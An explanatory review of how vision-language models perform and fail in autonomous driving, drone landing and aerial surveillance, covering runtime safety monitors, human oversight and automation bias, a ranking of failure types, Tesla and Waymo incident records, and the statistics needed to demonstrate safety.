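A monitor for unusual inputs usually compares a scene with examples that the system is known to handle, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which an object detector lists what is nearby and a language model converts the list into numbers that represent its meaning. The system then measures how close those numbers are to those for dangers such as "near human", so it can accept a ladder but reject a person on a ladder.

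In a test with a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version of the monitor flagged 82% of the dangerous scenes and 2% of the safe ones. With a different language model for the conversion, it flagged only 51% of the dangerous scenes. Such a monitor also can't react to an object that the detector didn't list.

Other monitors rely on the driving system's own uncertainty, so they fail when the system is wrong but its uncertainty is low. In another encounter in *AutoAgent0*, a pedestrian stood in the lane. The uncertainty monitor gave no sustained warning, and the car hit the pedestrian. The car using RSS avoided the collision.

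When a driving model explains itself, another check is to compare the explanation with the planned path. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 explanations and their paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes. They judged 50 explanations unreliable, mostly because they described something that the images didn't support. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched their explanations.

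This monitor measures the path relative to the lane, so bends don't distort its results as they may have distorted the comparison by Manalu and colleagues. But it gave frequent false alarms, and it can't detect an error when the explanation and the path are both wrong but agree. If Alpamayo wrongly wrote that an officer was waving it through and then drove through, the monitor would find no mismatch.

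### Using a VLM as the safeguard

A VLM may catch errors that the other safeguards miss. A conventional detector may register a fire hose across the road as a low, flat object that a car can drive over. A VLM that recognises the hose and the fire engine beside it can infer that the car should stop. Waymo's burning vehicle is a similar case.

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, tested this with 235 computer-generated video clips. In 110 of them the car did the wrong thing, such as driving over a hose or braking for a stop sign printed on a billboard. The VLM first received a short section of the clip from before the outcome and output whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then received a description of the car's actual movement and applied a rule to decide whether that movement was compatible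 with its earlier answer.

This two-step method caught 85 of the 110 wrong responses, or 77%. The same VLM caught 59, or 54%, when it watched the video and gave a verdict in one step. The two-step method also raised false alarms from 9 to 15 among the 125 clips in which the car behaved correctly. These results show the benefit of asking the model in two steps, but the study doesn't compare a car that has a VLM monitor with one that has only conventional safeguards.

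In a variant of the test, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, the most dangerous kind of error. Its typical delay on a data-centre processor was 46.9 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel about 650 metres. That is too slow to prevent a crash, but the method could help engineers find mistakes in recorded drives.

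A smaller model can answer much faster. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, compressed NVIDIA's 7-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason1 until it answered in about half a second. A different way of compressing it reduced the share of hazards it caught to 10.6%, so engineers would have to test the exact version that runs in the car. In *VLM-AutoDrive*, NVIDIA's own researchers Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that even the uncompressed model missed nearly all the collisions in dashcam videos until they gave it further training.

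*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two 8-billion-parameter VLMs could spot a dangerous path before the car followed it. Each model received a camera image with the planned path drawn on it and was asked whether the path was safe. In 2,489 of the 15,321 test frames, all from the CARLA simulator, the path led to a collision within 2.5 seconds. Qwen3-VL flagged 4.6% of these dangerous paths and Cosmos-Reason2 flagged 39.1%.

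The researchers then trained a linear probe to estimate the danger from each model's internal activations instead of its answers. They set the alarm threshold using cases with known outcomes, giving more weight to those that resembled the scene being judged. With these changes, the monitors flagged 89.6% and 88.4% of the dangerous paths. The VLMs' activations evidently contained useful information that was missing from their answers, as in the probing study of small driving models.

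However, Qwen raised false alarms on 51.8% of the safe frames, and Cosmos on 44.5%. About a quarter of Qwen's alarms were real, because dangerous paths were common in the test. If only one planned path in 10,000 led to a collision in ordinary driving, and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, there would be about 5,800 false alarms for every real one. A car that braked for every alarm would be unusable, though the alarm could still trigger a milder response, such as a check with another sensor.

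Some engineers reject VLMs for the safety layer. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) instead uses a conventional planner and a database of facts about the scene, because a VLM may respond slowly and hallucinate. The tradeoff is less humanlike driving. The objection to VLMs is strong when the VLM would be the last safeguard before a collision, but weaker when it only adds a reason to slow down.

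### Finding somewhere to land

A car can often stop where it is, but a drone with a failing battery has to find somewhere to land. Existing recovery systems usually send the drone to a site that engineers chose in advance, which may now be full of people.

In *Drones that Think on their Feet* (October 2025), Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues gave this decision to a VLM in a simulated city. A depth program found flat surfaces below the drone, and GPT-5 ranked pictures of up to five of them. Lidar gave the chosen spot's position, and the drone flew there. GPT-5 then looked again from above before allowing the descent. If it refused, the cycle started again, with a limit of ten rounds.

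GPT-5 landed safely every time in two prepared scenes with one clear roof and one cluttered roof. From 20 random starting points across the city, it landed safely 15 times, always on open rooftops. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 53% and 89%.

Two of the five failures were landings on roofs crowded with ventilation equipment, and two were on highways, one of which already had a vehicle on it when GPT-5 chose it. In the fifth, the drone ran out of rounds after GPT-5 mistook pipes for birds and rejected a clear roof to protect them. The VLM was supposed to avoid the highways, which a distance sensor would have approved because they were flat and one of them was briefly empty.

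The instructions made this harder, because they required GPT-5 to select a site even if none was perfectly safe. That may be right for a drone about to fall, but one that can stay airborne should probably look elsewhere. The design also assumes that the camera and lidar still work, so it doesn't cover an emergency caused by their failure.

GPT-5 took 25.8 seconds per answer on average. A safe landing took about 2.2 rounds of two answers each, so the drone would spend nearly two minutes waiting for the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 3.8 seconds and did almost as well in the prepared scenes, but the researchers didn't test it across the city. GPT-5-nano, which stood in for models small enough to run on the drone, chose the clear roof in only 20% of trials in one scene.

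Ganai and colleagues reduce the wait by running the slow models before anything goes wrong. During normal flight, one VLM marks possible landing places, which takes about six seconds, and another model lists likely dangers, which takes up to 16. The drone stores the results, so when an alarm sounds, a conventional planner needs only 1.3 seconds to find a route. A landing place may have become unsafe since it was marked, so the drone still has to check it on arrival.

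### Drivers who are supposed to be watching

People can understand a police officer's gesture. They also catch errors when they expect them, as the safety driver did in the Corolla trial. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) tested driving programs trained with help from VLMs, and safety drivers intervened in 16 of 20 trials of one program and 4 of 20 trials of another. But these drivers were trained and were watching low-speed tests of systems that often failed.

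An ordinary owner supervises a system that works nearly all the time. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers each supervised a highly reliable driving system for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the system did not avoid.

Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers who had received reminders or explicit warnings about the system's limits crashed while looking at the object. They apparently expected the car to deal with it. A camera that checks whether a driver is looking at the road would have classed them as attentive.

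This matters for supervised systems such as XPENG's, in which the driver is the main safeguard against a misread scene. It also means that a better model can make drivers worse at catching its errors. If the model makes half as many errors but drivers miss three times the share of them, the number of uncaught errors rises by half.

### Remote operators and analysts

A remote operator usually starts with less information than a driver, because she may be watching several vehicles and has to understand the scene after an alarm. If that takes ten seconds, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 139 metres in that time. The vehicle therefore needs a fallback that keeps it safe until she is ready.

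*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies this arrangement to ships. After an alarm, a VLM picks a short manoeuvre from a pre-approved set or holds the ship in position, and a person can take over at any time with a joystick. The researchers tested the whole sequence in a harbour. Ships and hovering drones allow time for this handover, but a car on a motorway often doesn't.

Surveillance analysts have more time, but they may never see the model's worst errors. Suppose a VLM sorts 10,000 clips, 100 of which show a missing person, and flags 80 of those along with 500 others. An analyst who reviews every flagged clip without making a mistake would remove all 500 false alarms but never see the 20 clips the model missed. Reviewing a random 1,000 of the unflagged clips would turn up about two of those 20, which would show that the model misses some clips but leave the rest unfound.

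Analysts may also accept a wrong answer that they would have rejected on their own. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), where 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

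The radiologists were specialists examining the kind of pictures they read at work, and they did not have to react to an approaching vehicle. There is little reason to expect a tired analyst of aerial footage to be more resistant, although the task is different and an analyst may have stronger or weaker views about a blurred vehicle than a radiologist has about a scan.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

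A VLM can also explain its answer, which might help people spot mistakes or might just make the answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the model provided sources.

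The experiment used text, not road scenes, and nobody had to react quickly, but its result is still a reason to be wary of explanations like Alpamayo's, because a false explanation can be perfectly consistent. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Alpamayo's explanation for keeping its distance was that a vehicle was directly ahead in its lane, but the vehicle was in the next lane. A remote operator could not spot the error from the explanation alone and would have to check the picture. A box around the vehicle would make that quicker, if she had time to look.

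## Which failures would matter most in deployment?

If a VLM in a car called a parked van a lorry and overlooked a woman on a crossing, the two errors would count equally on a benchmark, though the second is more dangerous. Engineers can't remove every error before deployment, so they need a way to decide which ones to work on first.

### A way to rank failures

Five things determine how much a failure matters: how severe the harm is, how often the situation arises, whether anything detects the error in time, whether the vehicle can still recover, and whether the condition that caused the error also disables the safeguards. They fit into one formula:

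expected harm = frequency of the situation × chance of the error × chance that nothing corrects it in time × severity

Late detection, a vehicle with no room to recover and safeguards that fail together all raise the chance that nothing corrects the error.

A VLM's misses are more dangerous when its safeguards tend to fail in the same conditions, as some invented figures show. Suppose a person appears in a car's path ten times in every million kilometres, and the VLM misses one in 100 of them. If radar and the rest of the system miss one in 100 of the people the VLM misses, the car hits someone 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 times per million kilometres, or once in a billion. Now suppose glare causes the VLM's misses, and the only safeguard is a second program that uses the same cameras and fails in half of those cases. The car then hits someone 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05 times per million kilometres,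 or once in 20 million, which is 50 times as often even though the VLM's miss rate hasn't changed.

Suppose the same VLM also makes the car brake 20 times per million kilometres when nothing is in the way, and one time in 1,000 the car behind runs into it. That makes 0.02 rear-end collisions per million kilometres, 20 times the rate at which the car with radar hits people. But most of these collisions would damage a bumper, while hitting a pedestrian at speed may kill them. Deciding how many damaged bumpers are as bad as one death is a moral question, so measurement alone can't complete the ranking.

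### Why a benchmark can't supply the ranking

One model can score higher than another and still be more dangerous. Suppose model A gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and model B gets only 50 wrong, but two of A's errors and ten of B's are failures to detect a person in the car's path. B scores 95% and A scores 90%, yet B misses five times as many people.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows that many perception errors can be harmless. The study covers 3D object detectors, not VLMs, and rates each error partly by how hard the car would have to brake. On nuScenes, 70% to 84% of missed objects counted as safe by the braking measure, and 76% to 93% of false detections by another. The method still overstates the danger because it uses no lane or map information. Roughly 90% of the missed cars it rated critical weren't in the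 self-driving car's path.

Each benchmark also has its own mix of situations. For example, hazards appeared in 89% of the pictures from Bangladesh because the researchers picked difficult scenes.

*Drive-P2D* (2026) sorts errors by cause, separating faulty reasoning from overlooked cues such as brake lights, turn signals and gestures. This gives a developer an idea of what to fix, but the labels don't reflect how dangerous an error is. An overlooked brake light 20 metres ahead gets the same label as one on the far side of the street.

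### Six failures, ranked

The table ranks six failures from 1 (most harmful) to 6. Its three columns of ranks cover, from left to right, a VLM that drives a camera-only car, one that advises a planner with positions from lidar and radar, and one that flies a small drone with no other obstacle sensor. The ranks are judgements based on the five factors, not measurements, and neighbouring ranks could easily swap.

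| Failure | Car, VLM steers | Car, VLM advises | Drone, VLM flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person in the path | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong distance or closing speed | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Confident claim about something unseen | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Misread sign or gesture | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Reversed yes or no | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Needless stopping | 6 | 4 | 5 |

**Missing a person in the path** matters most when the VLM steers, because the harm can be fatal and the model won't raise an alarm about someone it hasn't detected. The same applies to missing a vehicle. In one example in *DriveSafe* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL missed a sedan in the car's own lane. In another, it labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian, which is less serious because a car should avoid both, though a planner might underestimate the cyclist's speed. When the VLM only advises, lidar can still detect the person. A drone at cruising height rarely has anyone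 in its path, so this risk is mostly at take-off and landing.

**A wrong distance or closing speed** can occur at almost any moment in traffic. The time left before a collision is:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

If a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary lorry 50 metres away, and the VLM judges that the lorry is moving in the same direction at 30 km/h, the car seems to have 9 seconds before impact but has only 3.6. This error is often easier to correct than a missed person, because the lorry looks larger in each new image. It matters least when the VLM acts as an adviser, since the planner should be using measured distances anyway.

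Overestimating distance matters most for a drone, which spends much of its flight approaching trees, walls and cables. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 16.7 metres to stop. If the model overestimates distances by 25%, an error that some benchmarks accept as correct, the drone starts braking 13.3 metres from a wall, hits it at about 4.5 metres per second and may then fall on someone.

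**A confident claim about something unseen** ranks third for a car, whether the VLM steers or advises. If the model reports that nobody is behind a parked van, lidar can't check the claim, because the van blocks the laser too. Models can also invent a whole scene. In *RiskCueBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice early signs of danger in videos, Gemini described an empty underground car park when the video showed a car driving the wrong way into the driver's lane. Another sensor would contradict that error at once, so it is less dangerous than a false claim about the space behind the van, which nothing in view contradicts.

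**A misread sign or gesture** matters most for an adviser because interpreting signs is the adviser's job and the geometric sensors can't check the result. It ranks lower for a model that steers, but only because that model judges distances constantly and meets a police officer directing traffic much less often. It also ranks lower for most drones, since few have to obey road signs, but it would rank higher for one that took directions from ground crew.

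How much **a reversed yes or no** matters depends on how the system uses the answer. A model that outputs a path may never answer a yes-or-no question, and its written reasoning seems to have little effect on the path. But a planner that queries a model with "Is the road ahead closed?" may act on the one-word answer. If that answer is wrong, it is the opposite of the truth, whereas a distance estimate may be only 10% off. For a drone, the worst such error is a false "yes" to "Is the landing site clear?"

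**Needless stopping** usually does the least harm. A drone, for example, can usually just hover. In *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction* (2025), even models trained for the task sometimes mentioned a stop sign that wasn't in the video. Needless stopping matters more when the VLM is an adviser, because a careful designer will let the VLM slow the car but not speed it up, which makes unnecessary caution the error most likely to affect the driving.

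The ranking of failures for a VLM used as an adviser holds only while the planner keeps its own list of obstacles. Suppose lidar detects something low on the road, the VLM labels it a plastic bag, and the planner removes it from the list. If the object is a child who has fallen over, the VLM's mistake has disabled the safeguard that was supposed to catch it, and missing a person is again the failure that matters most.

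### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reports that Tesla had told the agency of four crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

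Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), that software didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before a crash. NHTSA had identified nine crashes by March 2026, one of them fatal. Tesla's responses to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

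The perception failure is therefore well documented, although the investigation continues. Common causes also belong in the ranking because the glare that hid the road from the driving software could also defeat the warning software, which depended on the same cameras, and a driver looking into the sun may see poorly as well. Tesla's analysis found that an updated warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and added six recent incidents for review. The agency also believes limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

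NHTSA's two records are evidence about a weakness of driving with cameras alone that a camera-only VLM would share. Neither record mentions a VLM. Axios groups Tesla with companies developing end-to-end networks, but that doesn't establish that FSD contained a VLM at the time of these crashes.

### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. From September 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the cars drove on because they judged that they were in the bus's way. An August software release had changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo had designed the cars not to obstruct buses, and this feature, meant to prevent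 needless stopping, caused a more dangerous error.

Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. NHTSA estimated that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The true rate of violations was probably higher, since police don't catch every one. Waymo pointed out that the sensors and software for avoiding people were still working. That lowers the chance of hitting a child, but the law requires cars to stop because children may run out from where nobody can see them.

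The recall report describes a wrong decision after the car had already yielded, not a failure to detect the bus. An earlier incident in Atlanta may have had a different cause. In ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo says its car approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible. If so, the car drove on without evidence that it was safe.

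A remote human assistant made the key mistake when a robotaxi passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car stopped for the bus and sent the assistant, in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Stopping and requesting help is what a cautious model should do, but the wrong answer defeated that precaution. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake isn't unique to robotaxis.

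In November 2026, two months after Waymo finished installing its software fix, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the installation. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as replying that it had received no citations since March.

It is not known whether a VLM played any part. Waymo says its foundation model includes a VLM, but neither the recall report nor the NTSB account mentions one. The recall report says the system "reasoned" that it should proceed, but that word could describe the output of almost any planning software.

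### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Two other Waymo recalls involve situations where a VLM might be expected to help. Six times in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

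Seven cars making the same mistake on one day shows a risk that testing one car would miss. Unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes from one another, the cars in a fleet may all run the same software, so one unusual road layout can cause many of them to fail within hours.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo robotaxi that detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit, but only slowed down and kept going. Better detection would not have prevented this, because the error was in the decision to continue. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Neither report mentions a VLM.

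### The death on Interstate 80

Early on 22 October 2026, a Tesla struck and killed a 71-year-old man walking across Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California. The driver told police that FSD was on. According to the California Highway Patrol's preliminary account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026), video shows the car travelling at about 70 mph, then braking and veering left before the impact. At least one other vehicle apparently hit the man afterwards.

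This account doesn't establish any perception failure. Police did not say whether the driver or the car detected the man, and El Balad's *وفاة رجل سبعيني في حادث تسلا تثير مخاوف جديدة بشأن القيادة الذاتية*, an Egyptian news report, describes that question as unresolved. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, attributes the braking to the system but also reports that police had not checked the vehicle's logs to confirm that FSD was active. It is also unknown whether a VLM was involved.

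When the system detected the man may matter more than whether it detected him. At 70 mph, or 31.3 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 70 metres to stop, plus 16 metres if it takes half a second to react. If it brakes over only the last 30 metres, it is still travelling at about 53 mph on impact. To tell whether perception failed, investigators would need to know when the man first became visible, when the system detected him and when the brakes came on.

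Nine days earlier, on the same freeway, another Tesla had driven through a closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he was asleep with FSD on, which investigators hadn't confirmed. If he was right, the system missed or misread the closure while the driver, its main safeguard, was unable to intervene.

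These events fit the ranking fairly well. The best-documented failures of the camera-only system involve vehicles it lost or never detected, while the recalls of Waymo's lidar-equipped cars mostly involve signs, signals and decisions. This support is weak because the two systems drive on different roads under different supervision. Regulators also open investigations in response to reports, so the records don't show how common each failure is. Lidar doesn't prevent every collision with a person either, and NHTSA is investigating a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica in January.

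### Surveillance from the air

A surveillance drone can cause harm without physical contact by giving its operator a false belief about a person or place. The severity depends on what the operator does next. A mistaken alert may only take a minute of an analyst's time, or lead to armed police being sent to the wrong house.

False alarms are hard to avoid when real events are rare. Suppose a model searches 10,000 clips, ten of which show a real event. It detects 90% of the real events and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other clips. It then flags 9 real events and about 100 false ones:

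share of alerts that are real = 9 / (9 + 99.9) = 8.3%

About eleven in twelve alerts are wrong, although the model classifies about 99% of the clips correctly. Detecting all ten events would raise the share of correct alerts only to 9.1%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%.

A second model could check the alerts. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first model's, about 9 alerts would remain, of which 8 (89%) would be real. But if one model mistakes a shadow for a weapon, another with similar training probably will too. If the second model repeated half of the false alarms, only 14% of the remaining alerts would be real.

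The same arithmetic applies to mistaken identity. Suppose a drone is looking for one white van among 500 vehicles, and the model recognises the right van 97% of the time but wrongly matches 1% of the others. The model would produce about five false matches for each true one. If the van has left the area, every match is wrong, and a test that always includes the wanted vehicle wouldn't reveal this. The risk is higher when the drone changes its viewpoint, because models that recognise the same street in two pictures often can't find the same object in both. Once an analyst accepts a wrong match, everything the drone records afterwards goes into the wrong person's file.

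A wrong location is harder for the analyst to notice, because the picture may be correct. Suppose a drone 100 metres up points its camera 30 degrees below the horizontal at a house 173 metres away across the ground. An error of 2 degrees in the camera's tilt moves the calculated position by about 15 metres, and a compass error of 5 degrees moves it about 15 metres sideways. Either error can be enough to identify the neighbour's house instead. Instruments measure these angles more accurately than a VLM can estimate them, but the VLM can still mark the wrong roof in the picture.

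Missed events are the most serious failure in a search for a missing person. In the example above, the model misses one event in ten, and a search team may rule out an area where the model missed the person. Flying over the area again helps only if the second view is different. A tree that hides the person from directly above may do so on every pass at that angle, while a lower, slanted view might reveal them.

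How these failures rank in importance therefore depends on the job and on who acts on the alerts. Missed events and wrong locations matter most when analysts check every alert carefully, but false alarms and mistaken identity do immediate harm when an alert automatically sends a patrol.

The evidence for these errors comes from benchmarks and simulations, such as the test in which a misleading sign made GPT-4o mistake another car for the police car. It doesn't show how often operators act on a VLM's mistakes. Surveillance errors are also harder to notice than road incidents. Cameras on the school bus in Austin filmed the robotaxi that passed it, but a person whom a drone wrongly follows may never find out.

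### Rare situations or basic geometry?

Researchers disagree about which errors cause most of the risk, and the answer affects what a developer should spend money on. If most of the risk comes from rare situations, a VLM's general knowledge is valuable even when it estimates distances poorly. If most of it comes from errors in basic geometry, locating a parked vehicle correctly matters more than being able to explain a burning one.

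*Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) takes the first view, arguing that severe accidents often concentrate in situations that make up a tiny part of ordinary driving. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) concludes that these systems need better reasoning, not simply more data. *Dash2Sim* (2026) offers work zones as a test case and notes that 898 people died in them in the United States in 2023. Waymo's trouble with ramp closures and cones supports the case for better reasoning, since its cars had lidar and still drove into construction zones.

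Death counts like that one show that work zones are dangerous, but not that they matter most. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) gives crash statistics that allow a rough comparison. Crashes between vehicles travelling in opposite directions make up about 2% of the total, and 3.23% of them are fatal. Rear-end crashes make up about 34%. In 10,000 crashes, about 6.5 would be fatal crashes between opposing vehicles, and rear-end crashes would match that number if only one in 530 were fatal. A rare, severe type of crash can therefore matter less overall than a common, milder one. These figures also mainly reflect human drivers, who don't make the same errors as VLMs.

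The argument for treating geometric failures as the most important is that many of them happen in ordinary situations. The Teslas in NHTSA's investigation lost track of vehicles ahead of them, and the agency described the conditions that impaired their cameras as common. Waymo has also complained about VLMs' spatial awareness. It has a commercial reason to argue for expensive sensors, but the benchmark results on distance support its complaint. The sedan that Qwen2.5-VL overlooked was in the car's own lane, and understanding it took no special knowledge.

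*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) suggests a third answer, that the main risk comes from wrong decisions about hazards the car has detected correctly. In simplified form:

accident risk = (chance perception fails × chance of a wrong action then) + (chance perception works × chance of a wrong action anyway)

Suppose perception fails on one hazard in 10,000 and half of those failures lead to an accident. Suppose the system also makes a wrong decision that leads to an accident for one in every 1,000 hazards it detects correctly. Wrong decisions would then cause about 20 times as many accidents as failed perception. The flooded road and the school buses are real examples of such decisions.

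However, that result assumes that perception almost never fails. If it fails on one hazard in 100 and the other figures stay the same, failed perception causes about five times as many accidents as wrong decisions. The VLMs tested so far are much closer to this case. Geometry is therefore probably the more urgent problem for a VLM that steers with cameras alone. Once lidar and radar supply the positions, rare situations and wrong decisions make up more of the remaining risk, and a VLM's knowledge becomes more useful.

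Researchers could test this with crash records if the records showed what each system had detected and when, but the public versions often don't. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that US filings list one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems as active in three more fatal crashes, but the federal records are redacted.

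## What evidence would justify relying on such a system?

A model with a perfect test score may still make mistakes. The score only gives an upper limit on the model's likely error rate, and that limit is lower when the test has more cases.

If a model gets a proportion p of cases wrong, the chance that it gets n independent cases all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect score follows from:

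(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a model answers n test questions without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three. DriveAnswer, the benchmark that tests whether models decline when evidence is missing, had 2,830 questions in its main test. No model came near a perfect score, but one that achieved it could still be wrong up to 0.106% of the time (3 / 2,830). At ten judgements a second, or 36,000 an hour, that rate would allow about 38 errors an hour. A single mistake in the test would raise the bound to about 4.7 / n, or 60 errors an hour.

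### Repeated frames and harmless errors

The rule of three assumes independent cases, but pictures from a moving car are not independent. A car that takes ten pictures a second records 600 while following the same lorry for a minute, but they show little more than one situation. If the model misjudges the lorry in one picture, it will probably misjudge it in the next.

Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of cases:

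effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of questions per scene and r is the correlation between errors in the same scene. DriveAnswer's 2,830 questions came from 38 scenes, or about 74 per scene. If r were 0.1, they would be worth about 339 independent questions, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1% to 0.9%.

Correlated errors are also more dangerous. If the 38 errors in an hour occur one at a time, the model corrects each of them with the next picture, a tenth of a second later. If they occur in a row, the model is wrong for 3.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 53 metres.

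The study of 3D detectors in the previous section found that most errors do no harm, so 38 errors an hour doesn't mean 38 near-crashes. An engineer would do better to count dangerous episodes, such as when the model misses a person in the car's path for more than half a second. But a test contains far fewer questions about such situations. If only 50 of the 2,830 questions involved a person in the path, a perfect score on them would still leave an upper bound of about 6% on the error rate for such questions.

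### How far would a car have to drive?

Counting deaths avoids the problem of harmless errors, but deaths are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate a given fatality rate. Their benchmark for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 / 0.0000000109, by the rule of three). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

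Measuring the actual death rate takes much longer. Estimating it to within 20% with 95% confidence requires observing about 96 deaths, because (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the same 100 cars would take 400 years to drive.

Fleets are now much larger. At two million miles a week, NHTSA's estimate for Waymo in late 2025, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in a little over two and a half years. However, the calculation assumes that the same system drove every mile, so a company that releases new software every few months would have to keep restarting the count. The human figure also includes motorways, snow and drunk drivers, so a robotaxi fleet that stays in cities with mild weather and low speeds should have a lower rate even if it drives no better than a person.

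### Getting evidence with fewer miles

Near misses are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can measure them sooner. If they were 10,000 times as common, a fleet could learn as much about the near-miss rate in 27,500 miles as it could about the death rate in 275 million. Measuring near misses helps only if they have the same causes as deaths and the two fall in proportion.

In October 2026, the European Commission presented a UN working group with tests of two warning signs of a crash, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises papers on vehicle rules. Researchers ran the tests on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Both measures clearly track danger, but a fleet with half as many close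 gaps wouldn't necessarily have half as many crashes. A car that never detects a pedestrian also won't record a near miss with her, so near misses have to be counted with a separate sensor.

Engineers can also stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian in low sun once every 100,000 miles. If it handles 3,000 staged encounters without failing, its failure rate in them is at most about 0.1%, or one such failure per 100 million miles of ordinary driving. Meeting 3,000 of these pedestrians in ordinary driving would take 300 million miles. This method depends on knowing how often the situation arises and staging it realistically, and the result covers only situations that someone thought to list.

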